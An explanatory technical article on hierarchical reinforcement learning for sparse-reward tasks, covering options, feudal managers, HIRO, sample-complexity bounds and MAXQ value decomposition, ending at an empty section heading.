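# Hierarchical reinforcement learning for sparse-reward tasks: subgoals, options and how they fail

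## Sparse rewards and the two-level agent

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which an agent makes decisions on more than one time scale. A high-level part makes a few coarse decisions, such as which room to walk to, and a low-level part makes the many small ones needed to get there. These methods are a natural fit for tasks where the agent must take many actions to succeed and gets no feedback on its progress along the way.

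### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes the state of its environment, s, and takes an action, a. The environment then returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a policy, π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. Most of the theory starts with Markov decision processes (MDPs), which are tasks where the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

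The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The value of a state is the agent's expected return from there under its policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is its expected return after taking action a in state s. An agent that knew the best achievable Q for every state and action could act optimally by taking the highest-valued action each time.

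Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates those numbers from experience. After every step the agent moves its old estimate a little way towards a better-informed one:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is a small step size. The target is the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted estimate of the value of s′. If that estimate is uninformative, the agent learns little about s.

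Q-learning is an off-policy method, which means it can learn from actions that a different policy chose, including an older version of the agent's own. An off-policy agent can therefore keep its past transitions (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer and train on them many times. On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy does, so they need fresh data as the policy changes. Off-policy methods usually need less interaction, but they have often been unstable, and Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018) note in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that training several policies jointly makes the instability worse.

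### A maze with one reward

A sparse reward is zero except when the agent completes the task or some rare part of it. A maze from the same work illustrates the difficulty. A simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", starts at (0, 0). The goal is at (0, 16), 16 units away in a straight line, but a wall blocks the way. The only route runs along a corridor to (16, 0), up to (16, 16) and back to (0, 16), a total of 48 units. An episode, or one attempt before everything resets, lasts 500 steps.

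In the original maze, the ant receives a dense reward at every step, equal to minus its distance to the target, and the target moves from episode to episode during training. The sparse version fixes the goal at (0, 16) and gives a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 for everything else. This removes a problem with the distance reward. Along the correct route, the ant's distance to the goal rises from 16 to about 22.6 at the first corner, and is only back to 16 at the second corner, two thirds of the way along. An agent that greedily followed the distance reward would therefore press against the wall. The sparse reward doesn't create this trap, but it also gives the agent no guidance before it reaches the goal.

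A flat agent has no hierarchy, and its policy picks a primitive action (for the ant, a set of joint torques) at every time step. Its first problem is exploration. Until the ant reaches the goal for the first time, every reward it receives is zero. If its value estimates also start at zero, the Q-learning targets are zero too, so the updates change nothing and no action looks better than any other. The ant must therefore first reach the goal by chance, and random torques are unlikely to take it round two corners.

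The second problem, credit assignment, begins once the agent has reached the reward by accident. Luo's McGill University lecture slides, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define it as determining which actions in a trajectory are responsible for later rewards. One-step Q-learning does this slowly. If the agent keeps its values in a table and updates them in the order it takes the actions, the first success changes only the estimate for the last action. The second success can change the estimate for the action before it, because that action leads to a state that now has a value above zero. On a 500-step route, it can take up to 500 successful runs for the reward to affect the estimate for the first action. A replay buffer reduces the number of runs needed because the agent can repeat old updates, but each update still carries value back only one step. The Gradient's *The Promise of Hierarchical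 Reinforcement Learning* makes the general point that the length of the path determines how long learning takes.

### Options: actions that last

One way to shorten the path is to give the agent longer actions. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, worked out the standard formalism, the option. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set I, the states in which the option may start;
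- a policy π, which picks actions while the option runs;
- a termination function β, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there and hands back control.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The initiation set contains the states in which a door is present, the policy has the agent reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the termination function ends the option once the door is open. A primitive action is also an option, one that always ends after one step, so an agent can choose between short and long actions in the same way.

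If the agent picks an option, runs it until it ends and then picks another, its choices form a semi-Markov decision process (SMDP). This is an MDP whose actions take varying amounts of time. Sutton and colleagues state this as a theorem, for any MDP and any fixed set of options. The practical benefit is that Q-learning carries over almost unchanged. When option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in s′, the agent updates

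Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

where r is now the discounted reward collected along the way. The exponent k matters. An option that takes ten steps discounts the future ten times, exactly as ten single actions would.

Sutton and colleagues show the effect on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. A single move goes in the wrong direction one time in three. Eight ready-made options each take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. The first test is of planning, computing values from a known model of the grid instead of from experience, with the goal in one of the hallways. With single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep. After two sweeps most cells still have a value of zero, whereas with the hallway options every state has an accurate value.

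This case favors options, as the paper acknowledges, because the goal is where an option ends. When the goal is in the middle of a room, a planner restricted to hallway options can never fully solve the task. A planner with both hallway options and single moves had a close approximation of the value function everywhere by the fourth sweep. The learning experiments gave similar results. Options got the agent to the goal sooner, even in the first episode. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, the agent with only hallway options did worst in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving from one hallway to another.

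Those eight options were designed by hand. An agent can also learn its options from the task's reward, as the option-critic method does, or it can learn a single goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g). This low-level policy receives a goal g as well as the state s, so the same network behaves differently when the goal changes. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, fits this into the option framework by treating each goal as a separate option. These options all share one set of parameters, so what the agent learns about reaching one place can help it reach nearby places.

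### The feudal scheme

A two-level agent needs something to set goals for the low-level policy and reward it for reaching them. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Dayan and Hinton gave this job to managers, an arrangement that most two-level agents still follow in outline. They divided a grid maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters again, and so on, and put a manager in charge of each area at each level. A manager can order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the maze's goal inside the current area. Only the lowest level moves through the maze.

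Under reward hiding, a manager must reward the level below for following its instructions, whether or not this helped with the manager's own task. A sub-manager is rewarded for carrying out a foolish order and gets nothing if it disobeys and happens to find the goal. This rule is useful when the task reward is sparse, because the lower levels' reward does not depend on reaching the goal. They can become quite competent at getting around before the agent has ever found it. The drawback is that a low-level policy can collect full reward while the agent makes no progress on the task.

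Under information hiding, each level receives only the information it needs. A manager observes the maze at the same resolution as its orders and receives no information about how the level below carried them out. The sub-manager receives no information about the orders its manager was given. Each level therefore has far fewer situations to learn about.

Dayan and Hinton added the restriction that a manager updates its values only when the levels below it carried out its order. Otherwise, it would credit the order with results that the order had not produced.

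On a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system at first learned more slowly than one-step Q-learning because it wasted many actions on impossible or inappropriate commands. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters moved the goal. The system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored quickly because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze. Tests on mazes of different sizes suggested that the feudal system overtakes Q-learning earlier in harder mazes. Dayan and Hinton had put little effort into tuning either learner and advised caution in interpreting the learning curves, so the experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the gain.

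They also acknowledged the scheme's drawbacks. Every sub-manager must learn to obey every order, useful or not, so the scheme is better suited to settings where tasks change. The division into squares also made some learned routes worse than necessary. They were more concerned that high-level managers see the environment only coarsely. Two situations that look identical to a manager can have different futures, so the manager's own problem may no longer be Markov and, in bad cases, may have no solution.

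The theory was unsettled for a long time. The Gradient describes the original algorithm as one that suits a particular kind of problem and doesn't converge to a well-defined optimal policy. Diogo Carvalho, Francisco Melo and Pedro Santos have since proved that Q-learning converges with probability 1 at every level of a feudal hierarchy, a result summarised in AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024). Each level's environment changes while the level below is still learning, but they showed that the change is smooth and that Q-learning can handle an environment that eventually stabilises. This guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't bound the number of steps needed to learn, which is the main difficulty when rewards are sparse.

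### The two-level loop

Modern agents mostly reduce the feudal pyramid to two levels. The manager is the high-level policy. It learns from the task's reward, and its "actions" are subgoals, targets that it gives to the worker for a limited time. The worker is the low-level policy. It is goal-conditioned, chooses the primitive actions, and learns from a worker reward that the agent computes internally. The subgoal interval, c, is the number of primitive steps between two decisions of the manager. The version of Nachum and colleagues, which they named HIRO, runs as follows:

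1. At step 0, and again every c steps, the manager reads the state and issues a subgoal g, which describes a desired change in the ant's position and posture.
2. The worker reads the state and the subgoal and picks an action. The environment returns the next state s′ and the task's reward.
3. The agent computes the worker reward as minus the distance that remains, −‖s + g − s′‖.
4. It then rewrites the subgoal as s + g − s′, so that the instruction still points at the same spot now that the ant has moved.
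5. The worker's experience goes into the worker's replay buffer, and the task's reward goes into a running total.
6. After c steps the manager's own buffer receives a single transition: the state in which it chose, the subgoal, the total task reward since then, and the state in which the ant ended up.

Both policies train from their buffers while this goes on. Suppose, considering only position, that the ant is at (0, 0) and its subgoal is (1, 0), one unit to the right. If the ant moves to (0.2, 0), the worker reward is −0.8 and the subgoal becomes (0.8, 0). If it then slips back to (0.1, 0), the worker reward is −0.9. The worker therefore gets feedback at every step, from the first step of the first episode, while the manager's total is still zero and may remain so for a long time.

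In the options framework, each subgoal is an option that can start in any state and ends after c steps. Such an option is not strictly Markov, because its ending depends on how long it has been running as well as on the state, but Sutton and colleagues allow for this case and the SMDP theorem covers it. The theorem also assumes that the options stay fixed, whereas these change as the worker learns. The same subgoal starts to lead to different places, and old entries in the manager's buffer no longer match the worker's behaviour. Nachum and colleagues deal with this by relabelling, which means rewriting the stored subgoals to suit the current worker.

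The basic loop has changed little since. *S3* (2026), a method for choosing more stable subgoals, still starts from an environment that rewards the agent only at the goal. A manager issues a relative subgoal every c steps, and a worker's reward depends on how close it gets to that subgoal.

### Fifty decisions instead of five hundred

In the sparse maze with c = 10, the manager makes 50 decisions per episode, compared with 500 for a flat agent. The ant has 48 units to cover, so each of the manager's decisions has to move it roughly one unit.

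A manager that follows the SMDP rule discounts a distant reward as heavily as a flat agent does. Suppose the ant reaches the goal at the end of a 500-step episode. With γ = 0.99, a flat agent at the start discounts that reward by a factor of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. The manager discounts by 0.99¹⁰, about 0.904, for each 10-step decision, and over 50 decisions this multiplies out to the same 0.007.

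Some agents do have a larger discounted reward because they apply the discount less often. Nachum and colleagues apply the discount of 0.99 once per manager decision instead of once per primitive step. A reward 50 decisions away then keeps about 0.61 of its value, some ninety times as much as with per-step discounting. This is a different objective that gives more weight to distant rewards, and a flat agent can have practically the same one by setting its per-step discount to 0.999.

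The effective horizon does shrink. This is the number of successive decisions over which a learner must explore and pass back credit for a reward. In the table-based picture from earlier, the reward affects the value of the manager's first decision after 50 sequential updates instead of 500. (A flat agent can get part of this benefit with multi-step returns, which are learning targets that add up several observed rewards before relying on an estimate.) Exploration can also cover more distance. On open ground, an agent that takes 500 steps of equal length, each in a fresh random direction, typically ends up about 22 step lengths from where it began, the square root of 500. If it keeps each random direction for ten steps, the figure is about 71. But this assumes the agent can already walk in a straight line. In the maze, the worker has to learn this first, and until it does, the manager's instructions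 produce the same twitching as before.

None of this gives the hierarchical agent access to better behaviour. In a fully observed MDP there is always an optimal policy that looks at the current state and picks a primitive action, so a flat policy can match anything a hierarchy does. Sutton and colleagues say as much about options, and Klissarov and colleagues add that a restricted set of options may shut out the optimal behaviour altogether. Their example is a robot with a ready-made skill for opening doors that meets a door which is stuck and needs a push and a jiggle. (If the agent sees only part of the state the argument is weaker, because a good policy may then need memory, and a subgoal that persists for ten steps is a crude form of memory.)

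The case for hierarchy therefore has to rest on faster learning. Luo notes in the lecture slides that a flat agent can also reach the optimum but may take forever. In experiments by Nachum and colleagues, a single flat policy made almost no progress on tasks that HIRO learned, though closer comparisons are needed to tell which part of HIRO made the difference. But unless somebody supplies the hierarchy, the agent has to find it, and Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding it can take more experience and more computation than solving the task with a flat agent.

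## Deciding whether a task is worth splitting

A hierarchy can only speed up learning if the task has parts that the agent can learn separately. The agent usually also needs a way to tell when it has finished a part. A combination lock shows how important this second condition is.

### A lock with twelve presses

Suppose a lock has four buttons and opens after 12 correct presses in a row. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences, so an agent that presses at random needs about 16.8 million attempts on average. A failed attempt gives the agent the same feedback whether it had eleven correct presses or none.

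With a light that comes on after every third press if the last three were correct, the agent can search for each three-press segment separately. Each segment has only 4³ = 64 possibilities, so an agent that keeps each confirmed segment needs about 64 attempts per segment, or 4 × 64 = 256 in all. Even if the lock resets after every mistake and the agent has to re-enter the solved segments, this comes to about 1,920 presses, compared with about 200 million for random search without the light.

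This gain comes from the four signals. Without the light, a manager that picks one of 64 three-press segments four times in a row makes four decisions instead of 12, but it still has 64⁴ combinations to search, which equals 4¹². A flat agent with the light could solve the lock about as fast as the hierarchical one if it remembered the confirmed presses.

The position of the signals matters too. If they came after presses 1, 2, 3 and 12, the agent would need about 4 + 4 + 4 + 4⁹ = 262,156 attempts, roughly a thousand times as many as with even spacing. Almost all of those attempts would be spent on the longest stretch between signals.

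Signals that mark the wrong presses can be worse than none. The last signal, the lock opening, can't be wrong, but the lights can. If the second light comes on for an incorrect segment, the agent keeps that segment, solves the third, and then tries all 64 endings without opening the lock. It can recover only if it can discard a segment that a light has confirmed. If exactly one of the three confirmed segments is wrong, and the search can be limited to that case, there are 3 × 63 × 64 = 12,096 sequences left to try. If all three are wrong, there are about 16 million, nearly as many as at the start.

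### Parts that repeat

Repetition also reduces what an agent has to learn, because an agent that has learned one room has also learned every identical room. Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) quantify this reduction in *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. They divide the states of a task into blocks, such as the rooms of a building. Each block forms a small task together with its exits, which are the states just outside it that the agent can step into. Two blocks are equivalent if their states can be matched up so that all transition probabilities and rewards agree. M is the number of states in the largest block, including its exits, and K is the number of different kinds of block.

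They measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward the agent misses over T episodes by not acting optimally from the start. Their learner uses posterior sampling: before each episode it draws one plausible model of the environment from its current beliefs and plans as if that model were true. For a flat learner of this type, the known upper bound on expected regret is

Õ( H^(3/2) · |S| · √(|A| T) )

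where H is the episode length, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. If the learner knows the blocks and which of them are equivalent, M√K replaces |S|.

In a building of 100 rooms, each with 20 cells and four exits, |S| = 2,000 and M = 24. If all the rooms are identical, M√K is 24 and the bound falls by a factor of 83. If they are all different, M√K is 240 and the bound falls by a factor of 8. Some gain remains because the learner only has to consider steps from a cell to the same room or its exits. Average regret per episode shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a factor of 83 corresponds to about 7,000 times fewer episodes for the same average. These ratios compare guarantees, and actual learning times may differ by much less.

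Sparse rewards make equivalent blocks more likely. Every room without the goal pays zero, so two such rooms can differ only in their layout.

The agent can get this benefit without acting through options, because the bound also holds for a planner that chooses single actions, as long as the learner pools its experience from equivalent rooms. Options reduce the computation needed for planning. Wen and colleagues compute one option for each "exit profile", a list of values assigned to a block's exits (say, high for the left door and zero for the right), and then plan only over the exits. With four profiles, each plan for the 100 identical rooms and their 400 exit states takes about 25 times less computation than a plan over the full grid.

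This depends on blocks having few exits. If chance affects which exit the agent leaves by, the general guarantee may need up to (H/ε)ⁿ profiles for a block with n exits, where ε is the desired accuracy. With H/ε = 10, that is up to 100 profiles for two exits and a million for six. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the guarantee impractical because of this exponential growth. In blocks where each policy always leaves by one particular exit, one profile per exit is enough.

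A lower upper bound doesn't prove that the hierarchical learner beats the best flat one. For that, Drappo, Robert and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Exploitation of Hierarchical Structure in Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning*, compared an upper bound for their hierarchical learner with a lower bound that applies to every flat learner. Their method relies on the reward being sparse. A worker that receives 1 for reaching its subgoal and 0 otherwise has a value equal to its probability of getting there, so the manager can plan with the worker's value estimates. In the notation above, with n now the largest number of subgoals in any block, they expect the hierarchy to win when

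K · M · n < |S|

If all 100 rooms are identical, the left side is 1 × 24 × 4 = 96, far below 2,000. With 20 different kinds of room it is 1,920, and with 21 it is 2,016, so the condition fails.

The comparison assumes that the learner knows the decomposition, including which room lies behind each exit, and that the best hierarchical policy is also optimal for the original task. The bound also includes a penalty for subgoals that even the best worker sometimes misses. Drappo and colleagues treat this penalty as negligible for most tasks, but it grows in proportion to the number of episodes, while the main term grows with the square root of that number. Over a long run in a noisy environment, the penalty could cancel the advantage.

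### Smaller states and shorter horizons

Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal (2023), in *Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, asked how many episodes a manager and worker need if they learn together. For a flat agent there is a known minimum. To come within ε of the best return with high probability, any algorithm needs, on the hardest tasks of a given size, at least on the order of |S| |A| H² / ε² episodes. (A logarithmic factor for the required confidence is left out here.) For a two-level agent, the minimum is the larger of two numbers:

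- worker: |S_l| · |A_h| · |A| · H_l² / ε²
- manager: |S_h| · |A_h| · H_h² / ε²

S_l and S_h are the states that the worker and the manager distinguish, and A_h is the set of subgoals. Each subgoal lasts H_l steps and each episode has H_h subgoals, so an episode lasts H = H_l × H_h steps.

Suppose an episode in the 100-room building lasts 500 steps, split into 25 subgoals of 20 steps each. The manager sees only which room the agent is in, and the worker sees only the agent's position within the room. Leaving out ε², the figure for flat learning is 2,000 × 4 × 500² = 2 billion. The worker's figure is 20 × 4 × 4 × 20² = 128,000 and the manager's is 100 × 4 × 25² = 250,000, so the minimum falls by a factor of 8,000.

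The saving disappears if the split is poor. Suppose the worker observes the full state and any of the 2,000 cells can be a subgoal. The worker's figure is 2,000 × 2,000 × 4 × 20² = 6.4 billion, more than three times the flat one. Adding subgoals raises both the manager's figure and the worker's. A worker that distinguishes every room also can't transfer what it learned in one room to another. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar formula for flat agents in discounted tasks. Learning to reach all |G| goals takes |G| times as many samples as learning to reach one, and the number of samples also grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). These counts are all for agents that store a separate value for each state and goal. A neural network can generalise between neighbouring subgoals, so a large subgoal space may increase the number of samples it needs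 by much less.

These minimums also differ from what a learner achieves. Robert and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee better results than these minimums, but did not establish whether any algorithm matches them. Their tests on mazes of 4 to 1,024 rooms followed the predicted pattern, with little benefit at 4 or 16 rooms and a large benefit in the biggest mazes.

### When a room can count as one state

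These savings depend on whether the manager can treat a whole room as a single state. *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives a formal test for this. The test uses a small high-level model in which each abstract state represents a block of states, such as a room, and each abstract action has predicted transitions and rewards. An abstract action is (α, β)-realizable if a single option comes close to these predictions from every state where the agent can enter the block. The option may fall short by at most β in the discounted probability of reaching each neighbouring block, and by at most α in the (rescaled) reward collected on the way.

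In one example, two entrances from the same neighbouring block lie 11 and 21 steps from an exit. At γ = 0.95, the discounted probabilities of reaching it are 0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57 and 0.95²¹ ≈ 0.34. If the model predicts 0.6 and β is 0.09, the near entrance passes and the far one fails. Lowering the prediction to 0.34 would break a second requirement, that the model never underestimates what an option can achieve, so the designer has to divide the states differently.

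If the model meets both requirements, the options that carry out its best policy lose at most

[ α(1 − γ̄) + β S̄ ] / [ (1 − γ)² (1 − γ̄) ]

compared with the optimum, where S̄ is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the model's own discount. This is a demanding standard. With γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.8, three blocks and α = 0, keeping the guaranteed loss below 1 (the highest possible return is 20) requires β of about 0.00017.

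Cipollone and colleagues also proved that γ̄ can be smaller than γ, which shortens the manager's planning horizon, only if the agent stays in each block for several steps and rewards are sparse in time. γ̄ must equal γ if an option can collect the maximum reward at every step inside a block, or if an option can leave a block in one step. The second case occurs in a deterministic grid with ordinary doorways, where an agent that has just entered a room can step straight back out. The high-level model may still have far fewer states in that case, but its discount stays the same.

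The paper's learning algorithm, RARL, needs a number of episodes polynomial in the number of blocks, the number of abstract actions and the amount of experience needed to learn one option. It takes the division into blocks as given and can't change it. The paper leaves to future work the question of when such a learner beats a flat one if no blocks repeat.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

In many sparse-reward tasks, the agent gets no reward for intermediate steps. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) study this situation in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, where they define a bottleneck as a smallest set of transitions whose removal cuts every path from start to goal. A bottleneck has zero-incentive dynamics if none of those transitions gives more than the base reward, which is usually zero.

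Molinghen and Lenaerts's main test is a cooperative gridworld with four agents and three laser beams. An agent can block a beam of its own colour so the others can pass, but dies in a beam of another colour. The agents earn 1 for collecting a gem or reaching an exit, lose 1 for a death, and get nothing for passing a laser. Molinghen and Lenaerts trained two subgoal methods, HAVEN, in which a manager sets subgoals for the agents, and MASER, which selects subgoals by their expected return. Over 16 runs, neither did better than VDN, a method without subgoals. Both subgoal methods could complete the task once passing a laser was no longer a zero-incentive step.

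One hypothesis is that both methods implicitly need subgoals to be rewarded. This fits how a manager learns. It learns from the task's reward, so before the first success its estimates give crossing a laser no higher value than walking to a corner.

In a smaller map with two lasers, the agents received a shared reward the first time each agent crossed each laser, in a form that leaves the optimal policy unchanged. VDN then learned a good policy much faster without any hierarchy, as a flat agent would on the lock with lights. Delaying this reward by up to four steps made the learned policy worse, and longer delays did more damage.

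They also showed that the rarity of rewards is a poor measure of difficulty. On a map with 101 transitions, three of which reach the goal, they disabled up to four of the unrewarded transitions. The rewarded share rose from 2.97% to 3.09%, yet a random explorer reached the goal less often. The subgoal experiments cover only two methods and one family of multi-agent gridworlds, so hierarchical methods that explore differently may do better.

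### Paying for the structure

Most of the guarantees above assume a known structure. Wen and colleagues assume the blocks and their equivalences, Robert and colleagues assume a set of subgoals sufficient for the task, and RARL starts from a finished partition. The algorithm in *Sample Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Best Policy Identification* (2026) recomputes the policies at both levels before every episode, but it also takes the subproblems as an input. *A Provably Efficient Option-Based Algorithm for both High-Level and Low-Level Learning* (2024) notes that most theoretical work on the benefits of hierarchy even assumes pre-trained low-level policies. The bounds do not include the work of finding these structures and policies.

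Suppose that finding the structure takes D episodes, that a flat agent needs F episodes per task, and that a hierarchical agent that already has the structure needs N. The hierarchy uses fewer episodes in total once the number of tasks exceeds D / (F − N). If D is 50,000, F is 10,000 and N is 2,000, it is ahead from the seventh task on. With a single task, D has to be smaller than F − N, which is plausible mainly when the agent can find the structure in one part of the task and reuse it in the rest. Processor time has to be counted separately, because an agent can use fewer episodes and still spend more processor time analysing them.

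The lock without lights is an extreme case. An agent that looks for useful segments by comparing successful attempts with failed ones must first open the lock, which takes 16.8 million attempts, and by then it no longer needs the segments. They would help with a second lock that used the same four segments in an unknown order, possibly with repeats, because the agent would have only 4⁴ = 256 sequences to try. Molinghen and Lenaerts raise the same objection to discovery methods that learn from successes, because there were none on their laser task.

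Reusing a hierarchy can greatly reduce regret on a new task. *Provable Hierarchy-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021) constructs tasks in which a learner without the hierarchy has regret of at least order 2^(W/2) √(H²N) over N episodes. A learner with the right hierarchy has to plan only at time steps 0 and W + 1, and has a tighter regret bound. But the paper also describes tasks that are formally compatible with a hierarchy and on which a learner that relies on it loses return in proportion to the horizon. A hierarchy can therefore be a poor fit for a new task even when that task resembles the earlier ones.

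### Questions to answer before building a hierarchy

- How will the agent detect that it has finished a part? If the designer supplies this signal, a flat agent should get it too, since it may do just as well.
- How long is the longest necessary stretch without a signal, and could random exploration get through it?
- Can a signal be wrong, and can the agent discard a part that it has already marked as solved?
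- How many parts are there, and how many different kinds? For tasks small enough to count, K · M · n < |S| is a quick check.
- Which parts of the state can the worker ignore? If it needs all of them, it has little to reuse.
- How many subgoals must the worker learn to reach, and how many exits does each part have?
- Does it matter how the agent entered a part? If the same subgoal takes 11 steps from one entrance and 21 from another, the manager may need to distinguish them.
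- Who or what will find the structure, what will that cost in episodes and computation, and how many tasks will share it?

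## Choosing what kind of optimum the hierarchy can reach

A hierarchy that speeds up learning can also lower the agent's final return. Klissarov and colleagues report that hierarchical agents typically need less data but perform somewhat worse. How much worse depends on what each part of the agent optimises and whether the agent has to finish every subtask it starts.

### Two doors and a window

Suppose a robot in a room has to reach a goal outside it in as few steps as possible. Door A is 3 steps away and 10 steps from the goal, while door B is 5 steps away and 4 steps from the goal. The robot could also climb through a window and reach the goal in 7 steps. The designer has split the task into "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and the "leave the room" subtask does not allow climbing.

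Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes the best policy overall from two weaker kinds of optimum:

| Kind of optimum | Definition | Route | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | The best policy with no hierarchy imposed | Window | 7 |
| Hierarchical | The best policy that the hierarchy can express | Door B | 9 |
| Recursive | Each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it | Door A | 13 |

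The recursively optimal robot leaves by door A because that is the fastest way out of the room. It would still use door A if the goal were 1,000 steps beyond it, so the loss has no upper limit.

With a sparse reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the three routes are worth about 0.93, 0.91 and 0.88, so the loss is small. But if the episode ends after 12 steps, the 13-step route earns nothing, and a robot that leaves by the nearest door reaches the goal from this start only when it happens to explore.

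The problem arises because "leave the room" can end in two places. Dietterich notes that earlier researchers missed it because each of their subtasks had a single end state. If the designer replaces "leave the room" with "go to door A" and "go to door B", the manager can compare 13 with 9 and choose correctly. A goal-conditioned worker gives the manager this kind of choice, but only to the extent that the subgoal specifies the final state. If a subgoal specifies the ant's position but not its posture, the worker can arrive in whatever posture is quickest, even one that makes the next subgoal harder to reach.

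### MAXQ: adding up the value of the parts

Dietterich's method, MAXQ, shows where the four lost steps come from. The designer writes a graph of subtasks. Each one has a test for when it ends, a set of actions (single moves or other subtasks) and a pseudo-reward, which scores the states in which it can end. The agent then learns a policy for every subtask. The value of calling subtask a from its parent i in state s is

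Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects to collect while a runs. C, the completion function, is the reward the agent expects to collect afterwards while finishing the parent task. For the robot, door A gives −3 + (−10) = −13 and door B gives −5 + (−4) = −9. The policy for "leave the room" maximises only the first term, although its choice of door also determines the second.

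If a is itself made of subtasks, V(a, s) splits in the same way. Dietterich's running example is a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid that must fetch a passenger from one of four locations and deliver them to another. Each action costs 1 and the delivery earns 20. The top task, Root, calls Get and then Put, and both of these call Navigate. When the taxi is one move from the passenger and the trip takes seven moves, the value of the state is

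−1 + 0 − 1 + 12 = 10

The terms are the reward for the next move and the rewards for then finishing Navigate (zero, since nothing remains), Get (the reward for the pickup), and Root (20 minus the penalties for seven moves and the putdown).

The agent learns C much as it learns Q-values. When a child ends after N steps in state s′, the parent's estimate C(i, s, a) moves a little towards γᴺ V(i, s′). Dietterich proved that the full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges with probability 1 to a recursively optimal policy, under standard conditions on exploration and step sizes.

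Each subtask must also break ties in a fixed order. If both doors were 4 steps away, they would be equally good for "leave the room", but the whole task would take 14 steps through door A and 8 through door B. If the robot kept switching between them, the parent task's learning problem would keep changing too.

In Parr and Russell's hierarchies of abstract machines, the designer writes a partial program, a finite-state controller with some choices left open, and the agent learns to make those choices. According to Dietterich, their algorithm, HAMQ, converges to a hierarchically optimal policy. If the open choice were which door to use, the robot would learn to take door B. But HAMQ has to flatten the hierarchy to do this, so the agent can't learn "leave the room" as a separate problem and reuse the solution elsewhere.

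### Exit rewards

MAXQ can also get the robot to door B if the pseudo-rewards reflect the reward still to come after the robot leaves the room. With pseudo-rewards of −10 for ending at door A and −4 for ending at door B, the policy for "leave the room" maximises the full sum, so it chooses door B, which totals −9, over door A, which totals −13.

From this starting cell, any pair of exit rewards works if door B's reward is more than 2 higher than door A's. Other cells restrict the gap further. From a cell 2 steps from A and 6 from B, door B is still better (10 steps against 12), but the gap has to be more than 4. From a cell 1 step from A and 9 from B, door A is better (11 against 13), so the gap has to be less than 8. The true gap of 6 leads the robot to the better door from every cell. No exit reward can produce the 7-step route, because exit rewards only change the robot's preference between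 its existing exits. To make that route possible, the designer would have to allow climbing.

Finding the true values means solving the rest of the task. Dean and Lin, whose method Dietterich describes, start by guessing the value of each exit, then solve all the subtasks, recompute the values and repeat. In the two-door example, the robot goes to door A if the guesses are zero. The recomputed values are −10 and −4, and in the next round it goes to door B. Dean and Lin proved that this process reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich points out that solving the hierarchy repeatedly may take as long as solving the flat problem. With a sparse reward, the agent may learn nothing in the first rounds, because no exit looks better than another until it has reached the goal.

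In practice, Dietterich used a cruder rule: the designer chooses some end states as goals, gives them a pseudo-reward of 0, and gives every other end state a large penalty such as −100. This worked very well on his test problems. He also suggested making a few copies of a subtask with different exit rewards and letting the agent choose among them. The exit profiles of Wen and colleagues, described in the previous section, apply the same idea systematically.

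Exit rewards can cause two further problems, the first of which is double counting. If the value of "leave the room" by door B included the exit reward, it would be −9, and the parent would add its own −4 and get −13. MAXQ-Q avoids this by learning two completion functions for each subtask. The one that includes the exit reward is used to choose actions within the subtask, and the one without it provides the values that the parent uses.

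The other problem is that the robot can get stuck in a loop. Suppose the task has a second room containing the goal, and the designer defines success there as reaching the goal or leaving the room, by analogy with the first room. From most cells, the nearest way to succeed is then a door back into the first room, so the robot walks back and forth between the rooms forever, succeeding at every subtask. Counting only the goal as success in the second room fixes this, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

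The two main families of current methods also differ in their exit rewards. In the framework of *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, an option trained on the task's reward receives the manager's value estimate when it ends, while a goal-conditioned worker receives zero. The worker's policy therefore does not depend on what the manager has to do next, as in the feudal scheme.

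### What the weaker standard buys

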